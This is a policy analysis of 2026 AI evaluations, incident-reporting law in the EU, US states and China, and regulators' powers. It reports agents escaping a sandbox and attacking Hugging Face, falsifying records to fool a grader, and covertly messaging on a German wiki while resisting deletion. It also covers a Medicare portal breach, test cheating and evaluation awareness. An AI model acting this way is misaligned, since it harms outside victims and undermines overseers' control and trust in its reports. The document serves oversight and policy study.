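Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These percentages are less precise than they look. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the nine runs are not independent observations.

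The clean record of the other five models proves very little. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

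AISI says it cannot estimate how likely such conduct is in other settings. It claims only that the behaviour was possible, which one case is enough to show.

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its test results when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tests support this, often by a wide margin.

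| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refusal by a second model that reviews its actions | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for another way after a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks off-limits infrastructure during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in a simulated workplace, with rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

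OpenAI built the test with off-limits infrastructure after the Hugging Face incident. It says it did not train Astra on similar set-ups, although it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. That makes the zero result more informative, because it does not just reflect training on similar tests.

AISI's test of Astra before its release was less reassuring. It simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available by accident. Other AI models generated all the responses Astra received, so it could not reach any real system. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

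Astra noticed the limits. In a subset of runs that AISI checked, Astra always discussed the scope of the task in its chain of thought. It often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out this kind of attack more often than previous OpenAI models. Astra had done much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of off-limits infrastructure. Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI placed its targets within the test set-up, while AISI placed its targets on a simulated internet. A regulator who had read only one of the findings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Astra's behaviour in the other setting.

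The thirtyfold drop between AISI's two versions suggests that clear instructions greatly reduce the risk, so a regulator could advise deployers to write them. But two cases in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 1.4%, and many customers will write vaguer instructions than AISI's.

### Replaying real work

Tests can come closer to ordinary use if they start from real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to its last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then checked the results for misbehaviour and graded its severity.

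The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as seriously misaligned, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. This closely resembles the office assistant that logs in with a partner's password.

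At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI considers the exercise more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety among customers, who use the model differently. A regulator could still ask a developer to repeat the exercise with tasks from several industries, if the customers agreed.

### When a model recognises the test

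Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also recognised tests more often. When the researchers varied this awareness directly, covert actions became rarer as awareness increased and more common as it decreased. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested.

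Apollo's later results on Astra, included in OpenAI's system card, show how common such awareness has become. At the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, Astra voiced awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting.

Astra otherwise did well. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model was so often aware of the test and Apollo had so little time.

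The highest plausible rate of bad behavior calculated above is too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 runs but suspects a test in half of them. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only about 500 runs reveal anything about its ordinary conduct, and the highest plausible rate doubles to about 0.6%. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, in which case the testers don't know how many runs to discard. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought tends to be shorter and less informative than its predecessor's.

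Replaying real work helps with this problem but does not remove it. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 0.76% in the original staff traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some reason to believe the improvement is real.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacked AISI's simulated targets only because it had worked out that they were simulated, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI is running further experiments on this.

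But a model can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude's beliefs made no difference to the affected organisations. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

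### Cheating also distorts measures of capability

A model's misbehaviour can distort the results of tests that aren't designed to measure misbehaviour. If a model gets the answer by exploiting the test environment, it may seem to have a skill it lacks. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

Britain's safety institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to get round the rules, sometimes by doing things the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the same problem. It found that agents can use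 their tools to cheat, and it built software to search its old transcripts for cases it had missed.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. METR measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person, and its estimate for Sol changed several-fold depending on how it treated cheating. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because treating a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while treating it as a failure ignores the chance that the model could have solved the task honestly.

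The compulsory risk levels in the Code and the thresholds in American state laws refer to capabilities, so a several-fold difference could decide whether a model reaches the level at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. The developer would have a lawful reason to pick the lower figure unless its framework specified how to count cheating.

### Who may test, and on what authority?

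Developers do most of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because a company's own staff know its models and their development best. Staff do know them best, and the system card for Astra includes several unflattering results, but the developer also chooses which tests to run and profits from the release.

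Outside evaluators bring independence and specialist skills, but they depend on the developer for access. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and had fast access to a version with a readable chain of thought on only two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time. The short period suggests that the Code's wording allows very limited testing. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitments, because the 20-day figure is only an example and Apollo was not the only outside evaluator.

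| Who tests | On what authority | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own duty under Article 55 | Full access and close knowledge of the model | It profits from the release |
| An evaluator the developer engages | A contract, which the Code requires unless an exception applies | Independence and specialist skills | The developer controls access and time |
| A state institute such as AISI or CAISI | A voluntary agreement | No commercial interest in the result | The developer can refuse |
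| The AI Office | The AI Act | Legal powers over the developer | Few technical staff for the task |

Illinois's auditors will check compliance and are not required to test models. Government institutes can add knowledge that private evaluators lack. AISI argued in 2024 that government-backed testers are uniquely able to bring national security expertise into an evaluation. But government institutes can also make mistakes. AISI gave its agents open internet access without monitoring designed to watch the tests live, and learned of the agents' conduct from a general security alert.

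interface's *Position Statement*, from a European think tank, proposes that the AI Office accredit and oversee independent evaluators. Accreditation could reassure developers that an evaluator will protect their secrets, which would remove one excuse for restricting access. It would also make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find anyone qualified. However, it would not by itself give an evaluator more than three days.

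### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, whereas an ordinary outside tester usually receives a nearly finished model shortly before release. Embedded evaluators could, in principle, watch a model change during training, read records of its in-house use and see which tests the company decided not to publish.

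This could have helped at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, because someone not responsible for the test might have interpreted the 27 June alert differently.

The usefulness of an embedded evaluator would depend largely on the terms of its access. In METR's investigation of the incident, OpenAI limited the dates under review and could redact non-public information. Under similar terms, an embedded evaluator would see more than the public does but could disclose only what the company allowed.

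The pledges are voluntary, and neither the AI Act nor the state laws require a developer to host evaluators permanently. The White House accord that both companies signed later in September provides for an external auditor, not an embedded evaluator. An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises once a year, while an embedded evaluator is useful mainly because she is present when something unexpected happens. Her independence would depend on who pays her, who can remove her and whether she may warn the AI Office without asking the company first.

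### How much weight should a regulator give to tests?

Even imperfect tests can give a regulator good reason to act. AISI's 122 runs could not establish how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, but they showed that it could deceive real people without anyone asking it to. Good behaviour in another test would not change that finding. Running the same test on two models also shows whether a developer's changes helped, even if the absolute rates of misbehaviour measured for both are unreliable.

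Tests can also be a condition for wider access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring Astra models to go through alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. Finding a problem at that stage delays the company, but it could prevent customers from losing data after release.

People can mistake a clean result for proof of safety. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced in December 2025 that no models in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. It added that the findings did not assess real-world risks. About seven months later, newer models sent deceptive messages to strangers in another AISI test. The earlier statement was accurate for the models and tests it covered, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding how much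 internet access to give the newer models.

On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Customers and officials who read the card on the day of release saw a less complete warning.

Some misbehaviour also takes longer to appear than a pre-release test can last. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discusses a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider in-house use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. The institute concludes that pre-deployment tests remain necessary but that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated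 authorisation.

The evidence from 2026 supports that conclusion. A regulator should treat a failed test as grounds for demanding changes, and a passed test as support only for the settings it covered. For the office assistant, 1,000 clean runs with read-only access to the ledgers would be a reason to allow read-only access, but almost no evidence of what the assistant would do with administrator access.

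Such a policy requires more information than a pass rate. The AI Office could ask how many runs each figure is based on, how the rate changed with different instructions, how often the model said it thought it was being tested, and how the developer counted cheating. The Code already allows the Office to ask for more samples from an evaluation. If an official learned that a rate of zero came from 100 runs, and that the model suspected a test in half of them, the official could ask the developer to repeat the evaluation with real tasks.

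## Which misbehaviour must be reported, and how fast?

A developer usually has to report misbehaviour only if it has caused serious harm. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and covers serious cyberattacks by a model. California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from 2027. The attack on Hugging Face may not meet the definition all three states use. None of these rules clearly covers another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a public wiki for weeks but did almost no damage.

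### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act has two reporting duties that share one definition. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
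- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident is based on harm, regardless of how the system behaved. It therefore covers ordinary faulty software that injures a patient but not an agent that ignores every limit it was given without hurting anyone. DLA Piper says that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised because they have to base their reporting procedures on them.

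Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, as soon as the provider establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. The Commission originally gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, which presumably delays the reporting duty in practice.

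The firm that sold the recruitment agent from the earlier example would then have to decide whether the deletion of 312 applications breached a law that protects fundamental rights, such as data protection law. The firm that sold the same agent as an office assistant would have no duty under Article 73.

The second duty, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of systemic-risk models and is already in force. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act sets no deadline in days.

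Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, in the copy from the Future of Life Institute, sets the missing deadlines. They run from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A root cause analysis can come later. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then files a final version within 60 days. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. According to act legal, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

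The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. Article 3(49) does not list such breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail, so a company could argue that the five-day deadline matters only if a breach also causes one of the four listed harms. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, points out that the guidelines aren't binding.

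### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
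- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first three require actual harm. The fourth is the only trigger in European or American law that covers what a model does, regardless of the result. For example, a model that falsely tells its developer's testers that it ran safety checks has caused no serious incident in the EU, because nobody has suffered any of the listed harms. In California, the developer would have to assess whether the false reports undermined its monitoring and showed a higher catastrophic risk.

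The exception for evaluations is sensible. Developers run honeypot tests to find deception, and a law that made them report every case they found would give them a reason to stop testing. The exception does not apply if the same deception turns up in ordinary programming work.

California's reporting deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the normal deadline is 72 hours. The duty to report applies to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones.

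### China's rules

China has no reporting duty specifically for misbehaving models. Under the generative AI measures, a provider that discovers illegal content in its public service must report it, but the measures set no fixed deadline. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators in China to report incidents above a set severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour.

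These rules apply mainly to the organisation whose network is affected. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital would have to report the incident within hours, perhaps without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. The developer could find that out from its logs but would have no equally clear duty to report it.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline for the first report |
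|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority | The harms in Article 3(49) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a systemic-risk model to the AI Office | The harms in Article 3(49) | Without undue delay |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatory to the AI Office | The same harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms |
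| California (SB 53) | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| New York (RAISE Act), from 2027 | Frontier developer to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315), from 2027 | Frontier developer to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| China, generative AI measures | Provider of a public service to the authorities | Illegal content | No fixed number of days |
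| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operator to the authorities | Incident above a set severity | 4 hours for most; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

### Did the EU rules require a report on Hugging Face?

OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends partly on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying, slightly more narrowly, that the Commission will not apply the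 rules to testing itself, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also dispute the Act's reach.

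If the Act applies, the next question is whether the attack was a serious incident. The definition requires an AI system, and the agents were probably part of one because they had tools and ran in a test environment. It is less clear whether the harms meet the definition.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | What happened at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Agents gained administrator-level access to parts of the platform, but Hugging Face locked them out |
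| Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Possible, because agents took users' log-in credentials and a private file |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, because agents copied four private repositories but destroyed nothing of known value |

The best argument is in the third row. Log-in credentials can be personal data, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. But someone would still have to show who breached which duty. Hugging Face has a duty to secure its users' data, but it is less clear what duty OpenAI had towards people whose data it never meant to handle.

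The Code is clearer. Its five-day reporting deadline for cyberattacks fits the events at Hugging Face very well, and OpenAI has signed the Code. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement when the decisive alert came on 19 July, its first report was due by 24 July.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that this incident was reportable. The attack probably was, but mainly because OpenAI had signed a code that covers cyberattacks. The Act's own list of harms supports this much less strongly, and a company that had not signed the code could reasonably argue that it did not have to report.

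Meta has not signed the Code, so if its agents carried out an identical attack, the AI Office would have to rely on the Act's general wording and its own non-binding guidance. A signatory could also argue that a smaller break-in was not "serious". If an agent deceived its developer for months without harming anyone, that would not count as a serious incident under either text.

### Did California law require a report?

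Only California's law was in force in July 2026. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three kinds of critical safety incident do not apply. Arnold and Llerena therefore tested the incident against the fourth and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their long accounts, and some later evidence weakens their argument.

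One requirement is deception against the developer. Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might only have been using every available means to solve their tasks, and that public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR later found falsified records and efforts to fool the grader, which suggests that some had. The grader was OpenAI's software, so deceiving it plausibly counts as deceiving OpenAI. However, METR found no sign of a plan to mislead human staff.

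The deception must also serve to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which broke a control but wasn't obviously deceptive. Their falsified records fit this requirement better, but OpenAI didn't run the kind of check the agents expected. A court would have to decide whether a model can undermine monitoring that doesn't exist, though the wording of the law seems to cover an attempt.

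The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena point out that it designed the test to measure hacking against a given target, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

The remaining requirement is that the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because most improvements in a model's abilities add to its potential for harm and this incident did little damage. But the August accounts showed that hundreds of agents had divided up an attack that nobody asked for and that their instructions ruled out. That is evidence of a propensity as well as a new ability. It bears directly on two events in the states' definition of catastrophic risk: an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control, although such conduct is still far from causing 50 deaths.

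The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it looked in July, but it remains uncertain. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had yet clearly met the states' definition.

Arnold and Llerena's more general criticism is sound. They argue that a report should produce the facts needed to judge an incident, but the states require a developer to report only once it knows those facts. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, California's deadline was 3 August, but METR did not publish the best evidence of deception until 26 August. OpenAI had the transcripts all along, but a developer that had not yet read them could honestly say it did not know whether its models had deceived it.

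Even a compulsory report would have contained very little. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained about that much.

### The agents on the German wiki

The second case began before the Hugging Face attack and did not involve a hacking test. OpenAI's agents were doing a timed web research task. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found that some wikis accept edits through the kind of request a browser normally uses to read a page, and began leaving one another messages on DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers.

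| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first probe a wiki |
| 24 May | An agent first succeeds in writing to DseWiki |
| 16–22 June | Activity peaks while a moderator tries to delete the agents' pages |
| 21–22 June | Someone visits the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses, and the activity dies out |
| Late August | Outside researchers discover the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their findings |
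| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |

Most of the dates up to June come from *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that also quotes the researchers. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers and ways round their restrictions. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* (Outlook Business), which relays a Reuters investigation, adds that when the moderator began deleting pages, agents created backups so they could carry on. About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI.

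Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Reuters reported that officials learned of it weeks before the company acknowledged it. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic, infers from the visits in June that OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not mention the wiki in a reply to Congress on 31 August, which he calls a cover-up. The visits suggest that someone at OpenAI looked at the wiki, but they do not show that senior staff understood what they were seeing. OpenAI says the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

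In a statement quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, OpenAI conceded that its practices for disclosing misalignment "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". The company added that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment.

The law gives little guidance here. Nobody was hurt, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a neglected wiki with messages would hardly count as serious harm to property. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a training company's commentary, goes through the harms in Article 3(49) and finds that the incident does not obviously match any of them. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches might apply, but OpenAI disputed a security researcher's description of the activity as attempted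 hacking. In California, messages about concealing activity might count as deception against the developer, but it would be much harder to show a materially increased catastrophic risk than in the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to satisfy, and the Commission would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" or within the five-day deadline. If the deadline applied and OpenAI understood its agents' role by 22 June, the report was due by 27 June. If OpenAI did not understand their role until August, a report in early September might have been only slightly late.

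Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubts that the July attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. She may be too confident, because OpenAI had its own warnings on 27 June and 4 July and resumed testing after both, and the AI Office would have needed to read and understand a report within two weeks. But a report would have told people outside the company that agents with an ordinary task had built a message board and resisted attempts to remove it. Someone might then have asked whether the same could happen in a hacking test.

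### The Australian Medicare portal

In the third case, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The breach was in the news by 23 September. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

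The Code would have avoided that mistake. Under it, companies are expected to file a first report within days, even if it is incomplete, and can record what they do not yet know. But it is unclear whether a breach of an Australian government site falls within the AI Office's remit, since the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market. In California, the breach would be reportable only if it met the same demanding test of deception and catastrophic risk as the other two cases.

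The Medicare case also shows a problem that shorter deadlines would not fix. The European and American rules in the table require reports to regulators or state authorities, but none requires a developer to tell the victim. Unless someone passes the report on, even a prompt one is of little use to a victim that has to change its passwords and check its records. Hugging Face had detected its intruder before OpenAI contacted it, but an organisation with weaker monitoring might have learned of the break-in only from the developer.

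Fischer and Presta describe a similar delay at Google. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The Code's deadlines would still apply in such a case, because they depend on whether a signatory's model was involved, not on who ran the test. The fourth kind of incident in the American laws involves deception against the model's own developer, so it arguably wouldn't cover a model that deceived only the outside laboratory.

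### Near misses

The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must still consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether to update their framework or a model report. If a serious incident later occurs, the report on it should also mention any related pattern of near misses.

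For example, if OpenAI had treated the wiki as a near miss in June, the Code would have required the company to consider whether its safeguards still worked. The AI Office might have heard about the wiki only after the attack on Hugging Face, as background to the report on that attack. Hennis adds that the Code suggests watching public forums for unusual patterns of use, which might have led an outsider to the wiki much earlier.

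Public sources can reveal some incidents that developers miss or do not disclose. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched the social network X for posts in which people shared their exchanges with AI systems. It identified nearly 700 apparent cases over about six months in which a system had deceived its user or acted against the user's wishes. The total does not show how often such conduct happens, because the method cannot confirm that screenshots are genuine or complete, and people are more likely to post strange behaviour than ordinary behaviour. The method also cannot detect incidents inside a developer's own systems, where most of the July events took place.

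### Incidents with several agents

Reporting rules work best when one system causes one harm at one time. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that incidents happen this way. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose, although nobody had told the algorithms to coordinate.

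The Hugging Face attack was simpler in one respect, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could read their messages together. Suppose instead that agents from two developers had met on a public wiki, where one posted stolen credentials and the other used them. Both companies would probably have to report, since the Code covers indirect involvement. But each would have only its own logs, so neither could explain the whole chain of events. The AI Office could combine the reports only if it realised they concerned the same incident.

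The reporting rules can also miss small harms that add up. If an AI office assistant deleted client messages at 5,000 accountancy practices, each deletion might be too minor to report. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but it assumes that each one was serious. A rule that counted repeated behaviour by the same model would catch this case if someone collected the complaints.

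### How wide should the trigger be?

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven choices that lawmakers have to make: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The choices depend on one another. A system meant to assign blame needs clear thresholds and named companies, while one meant to spread lessons needs many reports, including near misses, and has to make reporting feel safe.

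American aviation uses both approaches. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, and pilots can report near misses confidentially to a separate system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. AI rules in Europe and America have mostly relied on mandatory reporting. OpenAI's filing on the wiki suggests that a company will sometimes report more than the law requires, but the story was already public when OpenAI filed.

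Arnold and Llerena would widen mandatory reporting to cover events likely to change what the government or the public believes about a risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. They would let regulators adjust the list over time, because events that are surprising now may soon be well understood.

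One objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. If a company's agents performed a million tasks a day and were seriously flagged at the same rate as GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's replay of real tasks, the company would have about 630 events to report each day. The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and has many other duties. A warning about another incident like the message board could go unread among hundreds of reports of minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong folder.

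A narrower trigger would avoid most of this. The law could require a prompt report whenever a model, without authorisation, accesses or changes a computer system outside the company that runs it. This would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the wiki and the Medicare portal, as well as the Gemini break-ins, and nobody would have to measure the harm or prove deception. The number of reports would probably be manageable. Anthropic's search of its own records found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about, though other companies might find more.

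Such a trigger would miss misbehaviour that stays inside the company, including false reports to testers and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 4 July. Developers could report totals for these events every few months and report only the worst ones individually. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a short first notice and a fuller report later, so that paperwork doesn't take engineers away from containing an agent on the first day.

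Wider duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems, as the states' summaries on internal use may. The Code's deadlines begin when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's begin with discovery, so a developer that rarely reads its logs will have less to report. The minimum requirements and anonymised reports that Arnold and Llerena propose would also help with this. The Code helps a little by requiring signatories to check outside sources, such as media reports and social media, and to give users and other companies a way to report incidents.

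Lawmakers could also start the reporting period when a reasonably careful developer would have known about the misbehaviour. OpenAI could not then gain time to report the wiki by arguing that the people who visited it in June had failed to tell anyone senior. Regulators would have to prove what careful monitoring would have shown, which is difficult without the company's logs. But a developer that chose not to keep logs would be in a worse position than one that kept them and reported what it found.

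## What can regulators do when a model misbehaves?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to question a model's developer, test the model itself, order safeguards, have the model taken off the EU market and fine the developer. It must prove that the developer broke a duty before imposing a fine, but it can order the developer to reduce risk based on the danger the model poses. By early December 2026, the Commission had only asked questions. American states can seek penalties much smaller than the Commission's fines, and victims have to rely mainly on ordinary civil law.

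### The Commission's powers, step by step

The mildest power is the request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Even if nothing has gone wrong, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can ask a provider for the documents it must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

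Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Officials could then run their own tests instead of relying on samples the developer chose to send.

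Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. The Commission can also order the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article allows this where "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably ask why milder measures were not enough.

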